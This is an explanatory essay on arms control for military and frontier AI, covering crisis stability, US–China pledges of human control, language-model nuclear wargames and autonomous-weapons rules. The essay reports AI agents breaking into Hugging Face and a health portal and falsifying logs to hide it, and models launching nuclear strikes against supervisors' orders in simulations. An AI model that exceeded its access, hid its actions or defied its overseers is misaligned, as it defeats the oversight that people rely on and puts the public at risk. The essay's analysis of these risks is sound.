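# Objectives of Arms Control for Military and Frontier AI, and the Trade-offs Among Them

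## What arms control is for, and which AI agreements are proposed

Arms control is military restraint between rivals, whether they sign an agreement or each holds back for as long as the other does. The idea took its modern form around 1960. In *Foreword to the Issue "Arms Control"*, which introduced a set of essays in the American journal *Dædalus*, Wiesner (1960) warned that the United States and the Soviet Union each already had enough nuclear explosives to kill the other's population several times over, and that every further year of the arms race would leave the United States less secure. Treaties on missiles, missile defences, and chemical and biological weapons came later. Governments, humanitarian organisations and researchers now propose similar restraint for artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals concern AI in weapons and command systems, while others concern the large general-purpose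 systems that private companies build. These proposals serve different purposes, and an agreement that helps with one purpose can harm another.

### Arms control, disarmament and confidence-building

Larsen and Smith (2024), in *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, define arms control as an arrangement among political entities, usually states, to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential, such as the location, number, readiness or type of their forces. They also cite an older, wider definition by the theorist Hedley Bull, which covers any military restraint between potential enemies who share some purpose despite conflicting goals, even if they sign nothing. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, start from "agreements that states make", but they also give examples of restraint without a formal agreement, such as US and Soviet restraint in deploying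 anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. The wider definition suits AI better because much of what governments have agreed so far takes the form of statements. Arms control therefore means any agreed or tacit military restraint between rivals, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons.

Arms control does not have to mean fewer arms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first printed in 1960) that rivals might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different kinds of arms. In one of his examples, both sides should want a reconnaissance satellite if it mainly warns a defender of an attack, but should want to be rid of it if it mainly supplies targets to an attacker, and new evidence can reverse the judgement within a year. He also counted the nuclear test moratorium of the time as arms control, although nobody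 had signed anything. Each side abstained, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Such arrangements do not require trust, and Schelling suspected that two governments would reach an understanding more easily if they openly admitted how little they trusted each other.

Disarmament aims to eliminate whole classes of weapons in the hope of making the world safer. In the 1950s the declared goal was general and complete disarmament. This did nothing to stop the arms race, and by Larsen and Smith's account arms control arose in the early 1960s as a limited and more realistic alternative. The two overlap when rivals both accept a ban on one kind of weapon. But several recent bans, including the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, came from campaigns that lacked the full backing of the great powers, and Larsen and Smith judge that this limited the bans' effects. That precedent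 is relevant to any proposal to ban an AI weapon.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, describes two similar steps from the Cold War. The superpowers agreed on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972, the year of their first accords on strategic arms, and set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, the year they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Krepon thinks the limits on weapons made these steps possible. The line between confidence-building and arms control is therefore loose in practice, and some writers count confidence-building as a form of arms control.

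### The three aims of 1961

Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the standard aims of arms control in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*: to make war less likely, reduce the cost of preparing for it, and limit its scope and violence if it comes. These aims rest on a claim that sounded odd at the time, that hostile states almost always share some interests in military policy itself, where common sense expects the sharpest conflict. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls this claim the fundamental postulate of the field.

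The usual example is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose striking first gives a large advantage, and both governments think war is probably coming. Then even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its precautions alarm the other side, which reasons the same way. Both would be better off if neither side's forces were vulnerable to surprise attack, and they can arrange this together.

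Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, ranked the aims slightly differently in a 1967 article with Anthony Wiener. According to Arms Control Wonk, he put the "inherent stability" of the situation first, then fewer occasions for war, then less destruction, with savings lower on the list. Kahn in effect splits Schelling and Halperin's first aim into two, which seem to be how the opposing forces interact and which events might trigger a war between them. Two arsenals can be stable in the first sense even if border clashes and false alarms keep happening.

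His low ranking of savings fits a scheme that he and his colleagues had worked out a few years earlier. *Arms Control Through Defense* (Kahn, 1983) reissued part of a 1963 report that imagined perhaps 100 missiles on each side, along with very elaborate shelters and missile defences. With these defences, the threat would not grow much if one side secretly built up to 200 missiles. Neither side would therefore have to fear breakout, in which the other leaves or cheats on an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before anyone can respond. Kahn rated the scheme high on stability against surprise attack and expected it to limit damage if war came. He rated its dollar cost "medium to high", so by his own estimate a good arms control agreement might save no money.

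The conventional order of arms control's objectives became reducing the risk of war first, then the damage war would cause, then cost. Goldberger lists them this way in *The Future of Arms Control*, as "we normally think" of them. Not everyone accepted that order, and the strategist Bernard Brodie had most sympathy for saving money.

### Military AI and frontier AI

Military AI means AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, command or planning. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and private companies build most of them. Because the two terms are defined by use and capability respectively, a system can be either or both. A small image classifier that steers a drone is military AI but not frontier AI. A frontier model used to draft marketing copy also becomes military AI if military planners start using it for their work.

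The hardware has the same ambiguity. An AI chip in a data centre multiplies large arrays of numbers in the same way whether they come from medical scans or reconnaissance photographs. Engineers call such hardware dual-use because it has both civilian and military uses. Governments already act on this overlap. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

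Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable while bans on particular uses may be feasible. They draw an apt parallel with several agreements that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on poison gas, submarines, aircraft and exploding bullets. States restricted particular weapons or ways of using them, without trying to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. Most proposals for military AI follow this pattern, but limits on frontier AI would restrain the general technology itself, much of which is in civilian hands.

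Proposals for AI agreements also aim to prevent a catastrophe caused by frontier AI itself, which nobody was trying to do in 1961. The main fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Such a catastrophe could happen without a war or a hostile government. Critics of limits counter that it is valuable to keep a technological lead over rivals.

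### Putting the aims in one sum

To compare these aims at all, one needs a common unit. A crude one is the expected loss per year:

L = pD + C + qX

where

- p is the chance of a major war in a given year,
- D is the damage that such a war would do,
- C is the yearly cost of preparing for war,
- q is the chance, in a given year, of an AI catastrophe without a war, and
- X is the damage that such a catastrophe would do.

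Suppose, using invented figures, that p = 1%, D = $20 trillion, C = $300 billion, q = 0.1% and X = $200 trillion. War then contributes 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, and the AI catastrophe contributes 0.1% of $200 trillion, also $200 billion. So L = $200 billion + $300 billion + $200 billion = $700 billion a year.

In most years the world would pay only the $300 billion, and in a year with a war it would lose $20.3 trillion, so no actual year would cost $700 billion. Small yearly chances also add up. If p stays at 1%, the chance of at least one major war in fifty years is about 40%. For the AI catastrophe, at 0.1% a year, it is about 5%.

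Of the classic aims, preventing war lowers p, making war less destructive lowers D, and saving money lowers C. The newer aim lowers q, or X if the harm can be contained. The sum is most useful when a measure lowers one variable but raises another. If Kahn's shelters and defences added $50 billion a year to C, they would have to cut D by a quarter, from $20 trillion to $15 trillion, to break even. In an argument that many readers found repellent, Schelling wrote that weapons that can devastate cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles may be stabilising, because they tempt neither side to strike first. If such weapons doubled D, they would have to bring p below 0.5% to leave anyone better off.

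By this measure, an agreement is worthwhile if it lowers L by more than it costs. Part of that cost is verification, the collection and judgement of evidence on whether a party keeps its word. The rest is the compliance cost, which is whatever a party gives up or spends to obey, including lost capability and lost civilian benefits. The same loss should be counted only once, so if giving up a weapon makes a state easier to attack, that belongs either in the compliance cost or in a higher p.

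The variables also affect one another. Deterrence theory holds that wars can start because a state looks weak, so cutting arms spending (C) may raise the chance of war (p). With the figures above, a $30 billion cut saves nothing overall if it raises the yearly chance of war from 1% to 1.15%.

The formula leaves out three things. The first is who suffers the loss. L is the total damage to everyone, but a government mostly counts the damage to its own country, so a war on a third country's soil can seem to do little damage to the states that fight it. A state may also want a technological lead that leaves L unchanged, or even raises it, because more of the damage would fall on someone else.

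It also leaves out moral limits that cannot be expressed as costs. Donald Brennan's essay in the *Dædalus* issue that Wiesner introduced mentions people who believe that nothing can justify violence, not even preserving life. No value of D would change their minds. Someone who holds that a machine must never choose a person to kill is in a similar position, and a calculation showing that the machine kills fewer people does not answer the objection. Brennan also distinguished physical survival, political survival and the survival of a standard of living, which a single dollar figure combines. Henry Kissinger had suggested adding moral survival, which Brennan thought very important but left out because it would have complicated his discussion.

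The last omission is uncertainty about p and q, which is severe here because there is no record of nuclear wars between great powers, or of AI catastrophes, from which to estimate them. Raising q from 0.1% to 1% increases L from $700 billion to $2.5 trillion, nearly all of it from AI. Lowering q to 0.01% reduces L to $520 billion, with AI the smallest item. Two people whose estimates of q differ that much will disagree about limits on frontier AI even if they agree on everything about war, and the formula can identify the source of their disagreement but not resolve it.

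### Five kinds of agreement

The proposals for AI apply at different points in the life of a weapon. Human control is a requirement that a person make a given decision or be able to stop it. For nuclear weapons, that is the decision to use them. What the requirement entails is disputed, because a person may be "involved" by approving each target or merely by starting the operation. The American and Chinese accounts of the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen differ in scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "major military actions", whereas the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that President Xi Jinping called more generally for AI to remain "under human control".

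An incident channel is a confidence-building measure. The US–Chinese channel is meant to help calm serious AI incidents, but the White House did not make clear which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Rules on these weapons could ban some types and restrict the use of others. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) covers the latest talks in Geneva on such rules.

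Limits on forces or budgets cap quantities and need not mention AI. Limits on frontier training apply earliest, before anyone has decided what a system is for. One form is a compute threshold, a limit or reporting duty that applies once training uses more than a stated amount of computation. President Trump's remarks in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* show that Washington is far from accepting a slowdown.

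| Kind of agreement | Aim it mainly serves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Preventing war (p) | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, in AsiaOne, covers "major military actions" without naming nuclear weapons |
| Incident channels | Preventing war (p) | The US and China agreed to create one in September 2026, with no start date at the time, as InfoCom reported |
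| Rules on autonomous weapons | Making war less destructive (D) | States agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, and Anews reports that its legal force remains open |
| Limits on military forces or budgets | Cutting the cost of preparing (C) | New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, had an extension to 2026, but Larsen and Smith note that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
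| Limits on frontier training | Preventing an AI catastrophe (q and X) | Still a proposal; Trump said in September 2026 that the US would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported |

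## The case for putting war prevention first

Preventing war is the easiest aim for rivals to share, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a US magazine on defence policy, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Both presumably want to win the AI race, and uncertainty about the military value of AI makes both reluctant to accept limits on developing it. But neither wants AI to trigger an accidental war, especially a nuclear one. On this view, an AI agreement should first aim to prevent such a war, which the two governments can attempt without settling who leads in AI.

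Measures such as promises and communication lines also cost very little compared with weapons, so they only have to lower p slightly to reduce L in the formula L = pD + C + qX. With the invented figures used earlier, where a major war does $20 trillion of damage, lowering its yearly chance from 1% to 0.99% is worth $2 billion a year.

### How military AI could start or widen a war

One danger is that events move faster than leaders can follow. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Competition shortens the time further, because if one side decides faster, the other has less time to respond and so has a reason to automate too.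 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

False warnings are an older danger. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1% a year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises one false alarm every ten years. Over a century, about ten of its eleven alarms would be false. A leader who knows this should doubt any single alarm and look for other evidence, which takes time. AI could add to the false alarms, and because language models sometimes invent plausible details, it could also produce false evidence to support them. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the US military operation against Iran. The phrase leaves unclear how close the two countries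 came to war.

A false warning does most harm if people believe it, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, makes that more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that military officers may be especially prone to this bias because they are under pressure to decide quickly and the average officer may not know enough about AI to see where it fails. AI errors also tend to look plausible, whereas a broken radar may go blank. These are reasons to expect a problem rather than measurements of one. If this reasoning is right, a person could satisfy a rule on human control by approving every strike a machine proposes, without exercising any judgement.

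Automated systems on opposite sides could also drive each other to escalate. Suppose each side's system responds to an incident with some multiple of the force it detects. If side A's multiple is 1.5 and side B's is 0.6, each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.9, and the incident dies out. If B's multiple is 0.8 instead, each exchange multiplies the force by 1.2, and after ten exchanges it is about six times as strong as at the start. The outcome depends on both systems, so A cannot predict it by testing only its own, which gives the two governments a reason to talk to each other.

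Autonomous systems may also cause the first incident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to cover their tracks. Another OpenAI agent, according to Australia, broke into a government portal for health data. These were not military systems, but a government that found such agents in its defence networks would have to decide whether a foreign state had sent them.

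Finally, AI may make governments afraid of losing their nuclear forces in a first strike. Submarines and mobile missiles deter attack because an attacker cannot find them all, but AI that searches satellite images and sensor data might make this possible. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 90 if it struck first itself and suffered retaliation, and nothing if neither struck. It would gain from striking first only if it thought an enemy attack was more than 90% likely. If AI convinced it that it could destroy most of the enemy's missiles, its expected loss from retaliation might fall to 30, and it would then gain from striking first if it thought an attack was more than 30% likely. The enemy can do the same calculation, and has more reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. This could happen even if the AI could not find the missiles, provided both sides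 believed that it could.

No war is known to have started in any of these ways. Liao agrees that clear limits are needed, but says there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger, escalate or prolong a war.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have looked for some evidence by placing language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.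 The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The program also simulated accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the increase was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although full strategic war was rare. The rates for each model, as shares of its games, were:

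| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice when accidents escalated the lower nuclear options it had picked. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. In another game of the same scenario, Claude wrote in its reasoning that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

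GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This supports the worry about speed, although Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Threats also worked poorly, since opponents stepped back only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

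These rates are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne considered 21 games too few for firm statistics on every finding, and expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested. The scoring also favoured escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Real leaders who escalate further than their opponents are not guaranteed to gain territory or win.

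A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight models five times each, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the questions on escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either threatening or using nuclear force, but under 2% recommended using it.

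The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may reflect their real doctrines. They had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so we don't know whether the models were more warlike than people would be.

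The gap between 95% of games and under 2% of answers is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap may come from different models, the pressure of a continuing contest, and Payne's scoring.

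The wording of a question can matter as much as the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in the last round of a board game, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The models advised the only side with nuclear weapons, which could launch without risk of retaliation, and the instructions said that its leaders expected to win. When that side was already far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

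GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game but seldom used nuclear weapons in Payne's open-ended games, where the enemy could retaliate. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore recommend a strike in another, and armed forces cannot know from such tests how it would advise them in a real crisis.

Earlier experiments had found that models tend to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated world of rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. A 2024 US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues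 did include human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that game could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic worry is that leaders will use them for advice or analysis, and that the advice will change with how a question is worded or with the time limit.

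### The understandings of 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai (*Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*), they also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese government's summary repeated the point. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of this kind, while Israel and North Korea have not.

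In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of these had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. One possible explanation is that the resolution is broader than a promise about the final decision, which leaves a government free to automate the warning and communications systems around it.

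The US–Chinese agreement of September 2026 instead created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not specify what information each side would share.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm,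 such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

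Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but is much less precise. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

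On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed up to a joint declaration that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests that the three countries could agree to notify each other before missile launches. Russia already does this with both the United States and China. China has no such agreement with the United States, although it voluntarily gave notice of two ballistic missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. Such notices would also help with false alarms from AI, because leaders could check a reported launch against a list of planned tests.

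### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. War on the Rocks reports that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. On 11 September 2001, the risk-reduction centres of 1987 helped reassure the Kremlin that America's defensive posture was not aimed at Russia, according to ECFR. Russia might otherwise have mistaken preparations against terrorists for preparations against itself. The centres have also taken on new kinds of crisis, including cyber incidents from 2013.

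The hotline came nine years before the first accords on strategic arms, so Krepon's argument that limits on weapons made later confidence-building possible does not apply to every confidence-building measure. The United States and China could try an incident channel before they agree on any limits.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated behaviour to stop encounters between ships from becoming crises. A similar agreement for AI might cover how autonomous systems behave near the other side's forces or networks. A navy normally knows where its ships are and who commands them, but a government may not know that a private company's AI agents have broken into a foreign network. This is why Triolo thinks domestic reporting has to come first.

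The Cold War record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because we cannot know whether the 1967 and 1973 wars would have spread without a hotline. Governments can also easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from agreed behaviour can itself be an early warning, but does not expect these measures to deter a state that has decided to attack.

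### Whether an unverified pledge can work

Critics object that pledges of human control are too vague and too hard to verify. If "major military operation" is undefined, each government can classify whatever it automates as minor and claim to have kept its pledge. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a person made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

Supporters reply that a pledge does not need policing if both sides want to keep it. Suppose that each of two governments must either keep people in charge of some decision or automate it. Each values the outcome at 4 if both keep people in charge, at 2 if both automate, and at 0 if it alone keeps people in charge. Suppose also that automating alone is worth 3. If b is the probability that the rival keeps people in charge, then

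- keeping people in charge is worth 4b on average, and
- automating is worth 3b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + b.

Keeping people in charge is better whenever b is more than two-thirds. A pledge that raises b from 60% to 70% would therefore change the government's choice, even without verification.

The result changes if automating alone is worth 5, perhaps because the faster side would win a battle. Automating is then worth 2 + 3b, which is always more than 4b. Each side would automate even if it fully trusted the other, so a pledge without verification would achieve nothing.

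The reply is most convincing for the decision to use nuclear weapons, where saving a few seconds matters little compared with the risk of launching by mistake. It is weaker for the wider range of operations that Bessent described, because speed can win battles and, by Liao's account, China's army wants that advantage. Even in the nuclear case, the two sides' interests may not fully align. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. A government that wanted to frighten its rival might therefore see some benefit in giving up control.

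Even when automating alone is worth only 3, a government that secretly plans to automate still prefers its rival to keep people in charge, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would make the same promise as an honest government, so the promise alone is weak evidence. Regular contact could provide better evidence. If each side promptly reported its own accidents, including embarrassing ones that its rival could confirm, its rival would have more reason to believe it in a crisis. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

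## The case for making war less destructive

When prevention fails and war breaks out, arms control can still limit the damage (D in the formula). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to do this with binding rules on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres agrees, as do most states and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations. The United States, Russia and a few other military powers oppose binding rules. They argue that existing law already applies to these weapons, and some add that AI could spare civilians.

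The dispute over "killer robots" covers only autonomous weapons, which attack when their sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone whose pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

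In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a working description of these weapons. According to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If an officer sets a drone to attack tanks and the drone selects which ones, it fits the description. The chair distinguished this from a case in which the officer has personally identified a particular formation, so a missile sent after one chosen convoy seems to fall outside the description.

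### How the proposed rules would reduce harm

The ICRC wants bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and on those designed or used to attack people directly. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, contains more detailed limits. The group changed it before adopting a final version in September 2026, but the draft shows how such rules could work.

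The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the law of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. They have to make that comparison before the attack, and they can only guess if they cannot foresee where a weapon will strike. Under the December draft, states could not use an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

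The ban on targeting people has a different rationale. A tank has a recognisable shape and is nearly always a lawful target in war, but whether a soldier may shoot a person depends on what that person is doing. Someone who is surrendering or badly wounded is legally protected, and a farmer carrying a rifle may be a civilian. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the US broadcaster NPR that autonomous weapons may not understand such context as people do, and that the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high".

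Even a system that seldom makes mistakes could kill many civilians if fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters. A system that recognises 90% of fighters and mistakes only 1% of civilians for fighters would select 90 fighters and 99 civilians. The UN human rights office also worries that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations.

Restricting the remaining weapons to military objectives "by nature" would also make identification easier. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, whereas a house qualifies only if fighters are using it or plan to. Image recognition can identify a tank, but it may not detect that the fighters left the house an hour ago and a family came back.

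The December draft would also limit the area, duration and number of attacks. To see why this could help, suppose that an armed drone searches for military vehicles. The expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is roughly

E = n × A × t × f

where

- n is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour,
- A is the search area in square kilometres,
- t is the length of the search in hours, and
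- f is the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle it encounters.

If n = 2, A = 10, t = 5 and f = 1%, the drone would attack one civilian vehicle per mission on average. Halving both the area and the time would reduce this to one vehicle every four missions.

The limit on the number of attacks protects against errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose a software fault makes the drone mistake every bus for a troop carrier. Then f is close to 100% for buses, and even a small search area may contain a dozen of them. If the drone can attack only twice before a person reviews the results, it can destroy at most two. The same fault could affect every drone that runs the software, whereas a soldier's misjudgement normally affects only that soldier's decisions.

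Human supervision is supposed to catch changes the planners missed, such as an ambulance arriving. It requires a working radio link, which enemy jamming can cut, and this is one reason armies want autonomy. The draft therefore gives states the choice of ensuring that someone can switch the weapon off in time, building in a mechanism that destroys or disables it, or doing both. States should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning from new data in flight.

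These limits on area, time and supervision are weaker than the two bans because the draft introduces them with "should". The draft also has no separate ban on weapons aimed at people, although it recommends using autonomous weapons only against "military objects".

### The objection that machines should never decide to kill

Many supporters of these rules would object to autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. In his message to the Geneva conference in November 2026, Guterres described letting fully autonomous weapons kill as "crossing a moral red line". According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative argued in 2023 that an algorithm could never determine what is ethical, even if it could determine what the law permits.

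The moral objection to letting machines choose whom to kill is separate from the argument about harm. The objection hardly applies to an autonomous weapon that attacks only unmanned radar stations, but such a weapon could still do great harm if it mistook a hospital's equipment for a radar.

The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people rests on an argument about harm and a moral argument. If tests showed that machines recognise surrender better than soldiers do, the argument about harm would be much weaker, but the moral argument would be unaffected because it does not depend on how well the machines perform. A government that rejects the moral argument has no reason to accept a permanent ban, although it might accept a temporary one until the technology improves.

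The September text relies on law rather than ethics. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version cut the reference to ethical considerations after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. This may have made agreement easier, because states that disagree about the dignity of those killed can still agree that attacks must comply with the law of war.

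### The argument that existing law and better aim are enough

States in Geneva agree that the law of war covers autonomous weapons. If a weapon cannot be aimed at a military target, or its user cannot avoid excessive civilian harm, using it is already illegal. Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that new rules would either repeat the law or forbid weapons that armies could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a preparatory meeting in September 2026 at which the US delegation called for more work on how existing rules apply and for states to share their practices voluntarily. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

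India worried that rules might stigmatise new technology and impede legitimate research. Türkiye said that references to human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every stage of a weapon's use. A government might care about this in missile defence, for example, where missiles may arrive too fast for an operator to approve each interception.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much to the judgment of the state that owns the weapon. Austria warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". One army might decide that an eight-hour search over a city is a feasible way to distinguish civilians from combatants, while another might allow only ten minutes over open desert, and both could claim to obey the same law. With a fixed limit on area or time, commanders would know before an attack what was allowed,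 and a court would not have to work out years later what they could have foreseen.

Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. The claim deserves attention regardless of who makes it, because it could be true in several ways. Better sensors could find the right vehicle in a line of traffic. A more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead and still destroy its target. Nobody dies if the enemy destroys a machine, so it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot.

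But a bomb that lands within a metre of its target still kills the wrong people if the target was misidentified. Precision reduces harm to people near the target, while the ICRC's concern is mostly about misidentification. Total harm also depends on the number of attacks, and precise weapons may tempt governments to attack more often.

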